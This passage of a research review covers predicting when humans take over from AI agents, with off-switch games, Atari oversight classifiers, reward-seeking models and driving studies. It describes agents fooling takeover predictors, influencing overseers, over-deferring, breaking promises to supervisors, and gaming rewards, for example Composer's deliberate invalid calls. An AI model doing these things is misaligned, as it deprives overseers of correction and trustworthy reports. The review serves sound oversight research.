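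The way developers collect preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between options she can't compare, such as a cheap flight and one that gets her home for dinner. She may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes she always has a definite preference will treat the inconsistency as error, and will have less reason to defer to her. Letting people answer "I can't choose" would avoid the problem.

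### How a forecast weakens the reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. With another source, they write, the agent might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A takeover predictor is another source. Suppose it changes the agent's estimate of the chance that the action is bad, with the payoffs still +10 and −20 and a rational overseer who stops every bad action:

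| Chance of a takeover | Acting | Stopping | Deferring | Gain from deferring over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 98% | −19.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent should ask only in the middle row. The gain from asking is largest when the chance of a takeover is one third, and it falls on either side. A gate that asks whenever the probability is above a threshold will therefore sometimes ask when the overseer will almost certainly say no. In those cases it makes more sense to drop or revise the action.

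Whether the agent should revise its proposal or hand over to the user depends on what it still doesn't know. For example, the agent may be nearly sure that the user would reject the $640 fare with a seven-hour stop in Dallas. If another flight has a shorter stop at the same price, the agent can propose it without asking her first. If the shorter stop costs $300 more, the agent knows that she dislikes the wait but not how much she would pay to avoid it, so it should leave the choice to her and ask about that trade-off rather than the original fare.

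Acting on a forecast of the user's approval is harmless when little is at stake and she can see and undo the result, as when an agent sorts flights by price. Higher stakes increase the gain from deferring. If the bad outcome in the first row were −2,000 instead of −20, the gain would be 9.8 instead of 0.4. An agent also needs to ask some questions to get authorisation, not only information. A user who would have agreed to a payment has not yet authorised it, and an agent that skips the question because it's sure of the answer makes a decision she may have wanted to make herself.

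An accurate forecast that a human won't intervene can also lead an agent to skip a check that is needed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket will give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. As far as she knows, there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab is worth −840 to her if there is one and +430 if there isn't, an average of +49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. The robot correctly predicts that she won't intervene, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it doesn't ask and the shelf's contents may well fall. But if she and the robot both understand a question as a warning that it has found a hazard, she will stop the grab. A predictor trained on her behaviour without such warnings has no evidence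 of how she would respond to one.

Private knowledge can also be a good reason not to ask. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. Old code on the new system fails, for a payoff of -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of -5. When code and system match, the payoff is 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the agent always asks, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected payoff is 1.75.

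Garber and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the human knows, and can always ask if the human knows everything it knows. Between these extremes the effects are irregular, and giving the human more information can even make it best for the agent to ask less. In practice, an agent may wrongly believe that it knows everything relevant that the human knows. If it then stops asking, it also loses the answers that could have corrected it, much like the language model in Saketos and colleagues' work that got stuck after a few lucky reviews.

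### Learning while a supervisor intervenes

The off-switch game concerns one decision by an agent that already has the right goal, but an agent that learns over many attempts can pick up an unintended bias from interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. If this happens on half of its outdoor jobs, their average reward is only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside.

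Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as though no one would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent neither prevents interruptions nor seeks them. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property if interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, lacks the property, but a small change fixes this.

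Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this result. The usual model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, rewards and rules for how each action changes the state. They add a function

*P*_A(*a* | *π*, *s*)

which is the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is *π*. Without supervision, it is simply the probability that the policy chooses *a*. With supervision, the human or gate may substitute another action, and may examine the whole policy before doing so.

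An agent can respond to this in two ways. It can steer towards situations with less intervention, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also choose actions, or shape its policy, so as not to trigger an intervention where it is, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Whether an agent has either incentive depends on how its learning method values the future:

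| Learning method | What it counts as the future value of an action | Steers towards less intervention | Avoids triggering intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | The total reward the policy actually earned | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The value of the next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The value of the next action its own policy would choose | No | No |
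| Q-learning | The value of the best next action | No | No |

Q-learning ignores interventions because it estimates future reward as if it will always get to take the best next action, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but chooses its current action as if no one could change that action.

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods on a task whose flawed reward favored cheating. The agent could work in a simulation, where doing the job properly gave a reward of 0 and cheating gave 1, or in reality, where the rewards were 2 and 3. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and, if the policy cheated there, forced the agent to abort at a loss of 3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat in both settings and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened,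 and cheated there. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Each method had the same outcome in all 100 of its training runs.

The agents that got caught earned less, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. However, an agent that can't learn from changes to its actions also can't learn to avoid harmful changes. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which left an off switch alone in one environment, drank the whisky in this one, while the other two methods did the reverse.

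These guarantees assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action carried out. If a developer subtracts points for each takeover, the reward also depends on takeovers, and the proofs no longer apply. Selecting among trained agents can also bring back the incentive to avoid takeovers. A company that tests twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest takeovers is searching for the policy that scores best, much as evolution strategies do, regardless of how each version was trained.

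### Four ways to have fewer takeovers

Suppose developers do penalise takeovers, and the travel agent faces a 35% chance of a takeover because of the stop in Dallas. The agent may respond by finding a better flight, which is what the penalty is meant to encourage.

The agent may instead make the same flight look acceptable to the predictor. It could describe the fare as "one stop, good value", or press a plain "Continue" button before the page shows the length of the wait. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the honest fix and the disguise both avoid triggering an intervention. Both reduce the number of takeovers, so you can't tell them apart from the takeover count. In experiments, agents have learned such tricks against trained overseers.

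The agent may also influence the overseer. It could tell the user that short connections are risky, or wait to book until she has stopped watching. Neth worries that an assistant could have an incentive to change a person's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Garber and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which even an assistant that shares the human's goals may gain by tampering with what the human observes. This kind of gaming is particularly hard to detect from logs because the user doesn't step in, just as the predictor forecast.

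Lastly, the agent may defer too much. Suppose it loses 1 point for a takeover and 0.01 for a question, and asking prevents the takeover. It should then ask whenever the chance of a takeover is above 1%. This also lets it blame the user for almost any bad result, because she approved it. If the questions tire her and she begins to approve without reading, takeovers become even rarer and the agent's score improves. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result: agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. So a penalty on takeovers needs a matching penalty on questions, and neither penalty measures the quality of the work.

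In some cases the agent's interest in autonomy and the human's welfare coincide. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that can act or ask while a human decides whether to trust or oversee it. They prove that extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human if two conditions hold. The first is that asking is a burden. The second is that whenever one player alone changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a common score does. The second condition holds, for example, when both receive the same reward. A takeover penalty that only the agent pays can break it, because the agent then gains from avoiding takeovers that would have helped the human.

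### A predictor inside the agent or outside it

An agent with a built-in predictor can use it to plan, drawing on what it has learned about the task and revising an unwelcome action before proposing it. But it can also search for a version that the predictor misjudges. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one in ten unacceptable actions, and its errors on different versions are independent. An agent that tries ten unacceptable versions has a 65% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It can do this without intending to deceive, by choosing the version with the lowest predicted chance of a takeover. The overseer sees only the chosen version.

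With a separate gate, the agent has to submit each version, so the gate can count the attempts and, for example, refer the matter to the overseer after the second refusal. Developers can also train the gate on different data and withhold the agent's explanations from it, as some automatic reviewers of coding agents do. But separation doesn't remove the agent's incentive to avoid intervention. The supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment was separate from the agent, and evolution strategies still found a policy that passed its test. An agent that learns from the gate's decisions can gradually learn where the gate is weak, even if it never sees a probability.

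A separate gate also lacks the agent's private information. In the warehouse, only the robot has the information about the bracket. The gate would register a routine grab and an operator who rarely objects to those, and would let the robot proceed. It is better if either the gate or the robot can call the overseer and neither can cancel the other's call.

This still requires an agent that alerts the overseer even when doing so leaves it worse off. Two proposals address that by ranking the agent's objectives instead of adding them up. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps deference, truthfulness and the preservation of the off switch separate from the task reward and ranks them above it. Benavoli and colleagues give an instruction to shut down strict priority over the task. With such a ranking, no amount of task reward can make up for evading the overseer, whereas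 an agent that only receives a penalty of 1 per takeover will evade her whenever that gains it more reward than it loses. But a rule about obeying a shutdown instruction applies only once the human has given it. If she hasn't noticed a problem, the agent still needs a reason to report it, and a forecast that she won't intervene doesn't give it one.

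## Training experiments: models that imitate an overseer, and agents that exploit them

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent the worst mistakes by having a person watch an agent play Atari games and block its catastrophic moves. A classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions, then took over from her as a learned overseer.

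### A classifier replaces the human

Saunders and colleagues chose one kind of catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise the danger but didn't need to play well.

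Two of the researchers served as overseers. For 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, a human checked every frame. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. Each decision became a training example that recorded the screen, the proposed action and whether the human had blocked it. A neural network learned from these examples to estimate how likely the human was to block an action. It then oversaw the agent alone for another 12 to 24 hours at normal game speed.

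Letting a catastrophe through was much worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid misses. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raises it until the agent can learn the game. They could tolerate false alarms because the network substituted another action without interrupting anyone. A system that asks a user about every alert can't set its threshold nearly as low.

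Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the learned overseer, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt. This suggests that a learned overseer can stop an agent that is trying to break a rule, at least when the rule is as simple as "stay away from the bottom of the screen".

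Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. The penalized agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. So a long run without takeovers doesn't mean that an agent that is still learning can safely go without blocking.

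### How the agent got past the classifier

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. Learning agents tend to find this loophole. The first version of the classifier blocked the usual way of exploiting it, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

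That corner looks different from the rest of the screen, which is presumably why the classifier failed there. The agent exploited this failure without any knowledge of the classifier's weaknesses. It tried actions at random, and those that got past the classifier and earned points became more frequent.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. It is encouraging that the repair was quick, but two researchers had produced these labels for a rule they had written themselves. Records of ordinary users stepping in, often several steps after the mistake, are likely to contain many more errors, and no one can correct them by looking at a frame.

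### The labour behind the labels

The time a human has to spend overseeing is a simple product:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the overseer needed 120 examples of these attempts, which gives a little over four hours. Attempts were this frequent only because the agent was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year, because agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the ledges.

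The same arithmetic applies to takeovers. At a base rate of 2%, an overseer has to watch 6,000 actions to produce 120 takeovers, which takes about eight hours at five seconds per action. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes 167 hours, and 120 examples were enough to learn only a very simple rule. As an agent improves and takeovers become rarer, the overseer has to spend more time watching it to provide enough examples of when people would still stop it.

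*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reduced the human labour by changing the agent that the human watches. The agent learned to predict the results of its actions and planned ahead, which gave the classifier a better mix of examples. In a small island world where entering the water counted as a catastrophe, 1,000 steps of human oversight produced a classifier with 100% recall and 81% precision on held-out steps, compared with 96% and 70% when the human watched an ordinary agent.

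The classifier's precision would be lower in use than in the test, where Prakash and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the steps were dangerous. If 2% of steps were dangerous, only about 9% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. Perfect recall in the test also did not prevent every accident. With classifiers trained on 1,000 steps, the planning agent still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for the ordinary agent.

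### Learning when to ask for help

The Atari classifier blocked actions by itself. A robot learning from an expert can use a similar model to decide when to call the expert. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) call their version AIM in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. The expert watches the agent's first two runs and corrects it. After that, she is needed only when the agent requests help.

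Earlier methods of this kind call the expert when the agent is uncertain. Ensemble-DAgger trains five copies of the agent and calls the expert when their proposed actions differ too much. Thrifty-DAgger combines a measure of novelty with an estimate of risk. But an agent can be consistently wrong in a familiar situation, so the copies agree and the expert isn't called. It can also be uncertain about a bend that it handles well.

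AIM instead learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), which should be high if the expert would step in when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training minimises

E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) + 1)²] + E[*f* · (*Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ) − 1)²]

Here *a*ₕ is the expert's action, *a*ᵣ is the agent's, and the averages are over situations in which the expert has shown what to do. The switch *f* is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term pulls the score of the expert's action towards −1, and the right-hand term pulls the score of the agent's action towards +1 when *f* is 1. When *f* is 0, the agent's action gets no label, but it normally scores near −1 because it is so similar to the expert's. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions get the +1 label and the scores fall.

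A further term ties the score at each step to the highest score available at the next step, so high scores spread back to the steps that lead to trouble and the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. In a driving simulator, the agent's success rate was 82% with the term and 57% without it. Something similar might help with web logs that record a takeover several steps late, although it wouldn't show which earlier step was the mistake.

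The agent asks the expert for help when its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for situations it has met while acting alone. The expert then keeps control until the agent's proposed actions are close enough to hers. The threshold depends only on how the scores rank. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a takeover, and 5% of the stored situations are above the threshold no matter how good the agent is. But new situations can all score below the threshold, and on a simple test road the agent had stopped asking by 4,000 steps.

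Cai and colleagues compared the methods in the driving simulator and in a grid of rooms with doors. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time, whether the expert was watching or in control:

| Method | Who decides when the expert steps in | Driving success | Expert steps, driving | Grid success | Expert steps, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% | 2,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
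| PVP | Expert | 62% | 2,000 | 34% | 2,000 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Agent | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | Agent | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time in driving and 78% in the grid, so AIM's driving agent was nearly as good as its teacher. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In driving, though, the two methods used almost the same amount of expert time, and AIM's expert was in control for slightly more of the steps (24% against 21%). AIM's agent learned more from that time, and its success rate was about 40% higher. AIM saved a lot of expert time only in the grid.

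The experts were all neural networks that had already learned the task, and the paper includes no study with people. During the first two runs, the expert intervened whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than the tolerance, so AIM was learning to predict disagreement.

People don't take over every time an agent acts differently from how they would. A user who would have sorted flights by duration may let an agent sort them by price, because she can find the same flight either way. She may also overlook a real error. Disagreement may be the better signal for teaching an agent to act like an expert, but it's a poor substitute for a record of when people intervene. Measuring disagreement also requires knowing what the overseer would have done, which a web user usually reveals only by taking over.

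### Language models that follow the grader

Developers train language models with graders, automatic processes that score the models' outputs. When a model believes its grader rewards what its developers want, its behaviour doesn't show whether it is trying to do what they want or what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Its definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks a model in use, so it would cover a gate.

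In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe both parties because a model that learned only about the grader might conclude that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers use training documents instead of putting the preferences in the prompt because the model might then recognise a test.

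Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. Each version got a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

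The late version had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it was trained on any documents. Training it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents stated that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. An agent that behaves well in front of a gate might likewise do so only because it expects the gate to check.

The pattern was similar for preferences that don't matter, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while the outcomes of conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. The research group Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one style preference,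 the average shift towards the grader's choice was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring it out, the o3 versions reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The evidence that this behavior grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

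### Training on people's reactions

A takeover is a human reaction, which is harder to model than the result of a unit test. The best-known experiment on training with human approval is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then had people check the results under time limits. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of a reading test and by 14.3 points for programs, while correctness barely improved. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

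Products in use provide better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a model trained to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. Like takeovers, these reactions are rare and unprompted, and only about 0.1% of messages got one. The model's average score predicted the rate of hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot.

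Han and colleagues then used the score as a reward. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight on the score and by 28% with a larger one. But people often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained with the larger weight, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

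In Road Runner, the Atari agent found a place where the classifier was wrong about what the human would block. Meta's chatbot did get more hearts, so the forecast was right about the direction of the change, but hearts were an imperfect measure of a good conversation. A takeover predictor could fail in either way.

Delayed reactions are another problem, especially for an agent that should ask questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbot training at Meta, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users often don't react to an early clarifying question but reward the concrete answer that follows, so the models learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

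The opposite happened with Composer, Cursor's coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

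Composer had found a similar loophole in its tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A developer who trains an agent on recorded sessions and discards those in which the gate stopped the agent could create the same incentive.

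Of these cases, Composer is the closest to the excessive deferral that the theory predicts. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the number of questions alone wouldn't have revealed the fault. They found it because they also tracked how much work got done.

### From graders to takeover predictors

How much of this applies to a takeover predictor depends mainly on whether the agent learns from it. Meta's heart predictor was accurate when Han and colleagues used it to compare finished chatbots, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. Problems began when it was used as a reward. A predictor that only decides when a finished agent should ask is closer to the one used for comparison. The agent may still try several versions of an action until one passes, but it can't adapt to the predictor over millions of attempts as the Road Runner agent did.

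That separation is hard to maintain. If a company trains its next agent on sessions from the current one, as Cursor does, the training data includes the gate's decisions. Actions the gate held back will often look like failures, and those it passed like successes, so the agent can learn from the predictor even if nobody chose it as a reward. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model that has learned to satisfy graders in general could also treat a new gate as a grader, though they didn't test this with a gate.

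Retraining the predictor on new takeovers is the obvious defence. Saunders and colleagues suggested several rounds of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, and a single round of corrected labels helped a great deal. But their agent's failure was visible, because they could see it dying in the corner of the screen. If an agent learns to hide its errors from the overseer as well as the predictor, she won't take over, and retraining on the new data will reinforce the predictor's mistake.

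None of these experiments trained a language-model agent against a predictor of human takeovers. Such an experiment would need to measure three things during training: the predicted rate of takeovers, the actual rate when people oversee the agent without the gate, and the quality of the finished work. If the predicted rate fell and the actual rate didn't, the agent would have learned to fool the predictor. If both fell while the work got no better, the agent would have learned to avoid takeovers by influencing the people overseeing it, or by asking them so often that they had no reason to take over.

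## Driving studies: predicting when drivers take over

Drivers take over from assistance systems every day, and their cars can record these takeovers. This lets driving researchers study thousands of takeovers by real people, whereas Cai and colleagues had to use neural networks in place of human experts.

Driving studies of takeover fall into two groups, which roughly match two levels of automation on the car industry's usual scale. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and steps in whenever she thinks it necessary. At Level 3, she can read or use her phone but must take control when the car issues a takeover request. Researchers studying Level 3 mostly try to predict how a driver will respond to such a request. Those studying Level 2, or test cars with a safety driver, try to predict whether the driver will step in without being asked, which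 is also what a takeover predictor for an AI agent must predict about its user.

### Responding to a takeover request

In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict whether a driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well the driver would then steer. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed the data from 17. The participants sat at a 30-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel and pedals, and chatted, used their phones, read articles or did arithmetic while a simulated car drove itself along a rural highway.

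Each participant went through 45 events. In 18, an alarm sounded about 13 seconds before a hazard. Another 9 had a hazard but no alarm, and the remaining 18 were false alarms. Participants took control by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

The networks used data from the ten seconds before each event, including eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, the participant's current task and the car's motion. They were 96% accurate at predicting whether the participant would take over. They were 93% accurate at predicting whether she would do so in less than 2.6 seconds, in 2.6 to 6.1 seconds or in more than 6.1 seconds, but only 77% accurate when Pakdamanian and colleagues divided the times into five groups. They were 83% accurate at predicting the quality of the takeover, which depended on how far the car moved sideways.

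These results are good, but the experiment was small. The roughly 2 million observations are sensor readings from only 765 events, all in a simple simulator. The label is also ambiguous because it records whether the participant pressed the buttons. Someone who correctly ignored a false alarm counts the same as someone too absorbed in an article to react to a real one.

Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drew on a much broader set of experiments, taking 519 average takeover times from a review of 129 studies. They trained a model to predict these averages from features such as the driver's age, the type of alarm and whether the driver was holding a device. Nearly all the averages were between 0.69 and 8.7 seconds, and the researchers excluded one of 19.79 seconds as an outlier. A version of the model that used only the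 urgency of the situation had a typical error of about 1.1 seconds, and the best version used seven features.

The studies ranged from desktop simulators to real cars, and Ayoub and colleagues coded the realism of each on a three-step scale. The top step includes both real cars and simulators with moving platforms, so this feature can't isolate the effect of being on a real road. Each data point is a group average, so the model could help a manufacturer choose a standard warning time, but it doesn't show how far a particular driver will be from the average.

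Warning time matters because a driver who has been reading has to look up and work out what is happening before she can respond sensibly. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened the takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. With ten seconds of warning instead of five, a driver would therefore take control 1 to 1.5 seconds later but still have 3.5 to 4 seconds more to deal with the hazard. She may need that time because she still has to stabilise the car after taking the wheel. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite research in which drivers took 40 seconds to do so.

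A car can also use a forecast of the driver's response to decide how much distraction to allow. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that the car should warn the driver to pay less attention to her phone if she would need more time to take over than the car could give her. An AI agent could similarly forecast how soon its overseer would answer a question, but this forecast is useful only once the agent has a reason to ask.

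### The Munich test drives

The Technical University of Munich and the carmaker BMW made an early large attempt to predict takeovers from recorded drives. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the project, parts of which Kuhn had published in 2020 and 2021. BMW's prototypes had driven themselves around Munich for six months with a safety driver at the wheel. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, moments when the automation switches off and the human regains control. Another month of driving later brought the total to 2,624.

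Kuhn collected the ten seconds of data before each disengagement and an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second stretches of uneventful driving. He then trained neural networks to tell the two apart from three seconds of data at a time. He argued that because a test car needs a safety driver anyway, the driver's interventions can be used to label failures at no extra cost.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
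|---|---|---|
| The car's motion (speed, steering angle, acceleration and turning rate) | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| The car's planned path for the next three seconds | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Images from the front camera | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three, by averaging their predictions | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The planned paths are the most interesting input for anyone building an AI agent. Each new plan largely overlapped with the previous one in uneventful driving, but successive plans often conflicted before a disengagement. In one example, the car kept planning a lane change, with sharper and sharper turns, but never made it. The path model did better than the motion model when the disengagement was more than three seconds away, and slightly worse within three seconds, when the trouble had begun to affect how the car moved.

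Kuhn also compared his approach with methods that don't learn from recorded disengagements. One of them trains five copies of a steering network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. It had an AUROC of 0.635, against 0.917 for his best camera model at that stage. This fits the robot experiments, in which AIM learned more from its expert's time than methods that ask for help when copies of the agent disagree. Another method compares the car's steering with that of a separate network. Its inventors had reported 90% accuracy five seconds ahead for a Tesla on highways, but its AUROC in Kuhn's test was only 0.578, so results from one fleet may be a poor guide to results from another.

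### How many warnings would be right?

Kuhn's combined model detected over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. Half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement, so about 85% of its warnings in the test would be right. Disengagements are much rarer in ordinary driving, so with the same error rates, a much smaller share of its warnings would be right.

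Suppose the driver takes over once an hour. An hour contains 360 ten-second stretches, and one of them leads to a takeover. If the model makes one decision per stretch at the same rates, it will catch that takeover 86% of the time and raise about 54 false alarms in the other 359 stretches. Fewer than 2% of its warnings will be right. With five takeovers an hour, about 7% will be right. For half the warnings to be right at one takeover an hour, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.24%.

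A driver would not put up with a needless warning almost every minute, but the car can respond to a prediction without warning her. Kuhn suggests that it could switch to a more cautious driving mode when the predicted probability of a takeover is high. A false alarm would then slow the car slightly without demanding her attention. An AI agent could do something similar by saving a draft instead of sending an email, or by holding a fare instead of buying it.

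Some of the model's success may come from recognising difficult places. The prototypes drove faster in the uneventful stretches than before disengagements, and the motion model seems to have relied on that difference. Most of its false alarms came during unusually slow uneventful driving, and most of its misses during unusually fast driving before a disengagement. A model can do well on such a test by learning that a busy junction is riskier than an open road. To be useful at that junction, it would have to identify the rare pass that ends in a takeover.

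The disengagements were also of two kinds. Sometimes the safety driver judged a situation too dangerous or complex and took control, and sometimes the car's safety system switched the automation off because it had violated a requirement. Kuhn trained on both together and proposed separating them in future work. His 89.1% accuracy therefore covers both kinds, and the accuracy for human takeovers alone could be higher or lower.

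### ADAS-TO: takeovers in ordinary cars

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a newer and much larger collection of 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after a disengagement and includes road video, the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and the car's motion. About two thirds of the clips come from cars running the manufacturer's assistance system, and the rest come from cars controlled by openpilot, an open-source alternative.

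Wang and Zhou checked the video and signals by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along her lane or behind another car. They then looked at whether drivers take over when the gap to the car ahead is closing faster than they would allow if they were driving themselves.

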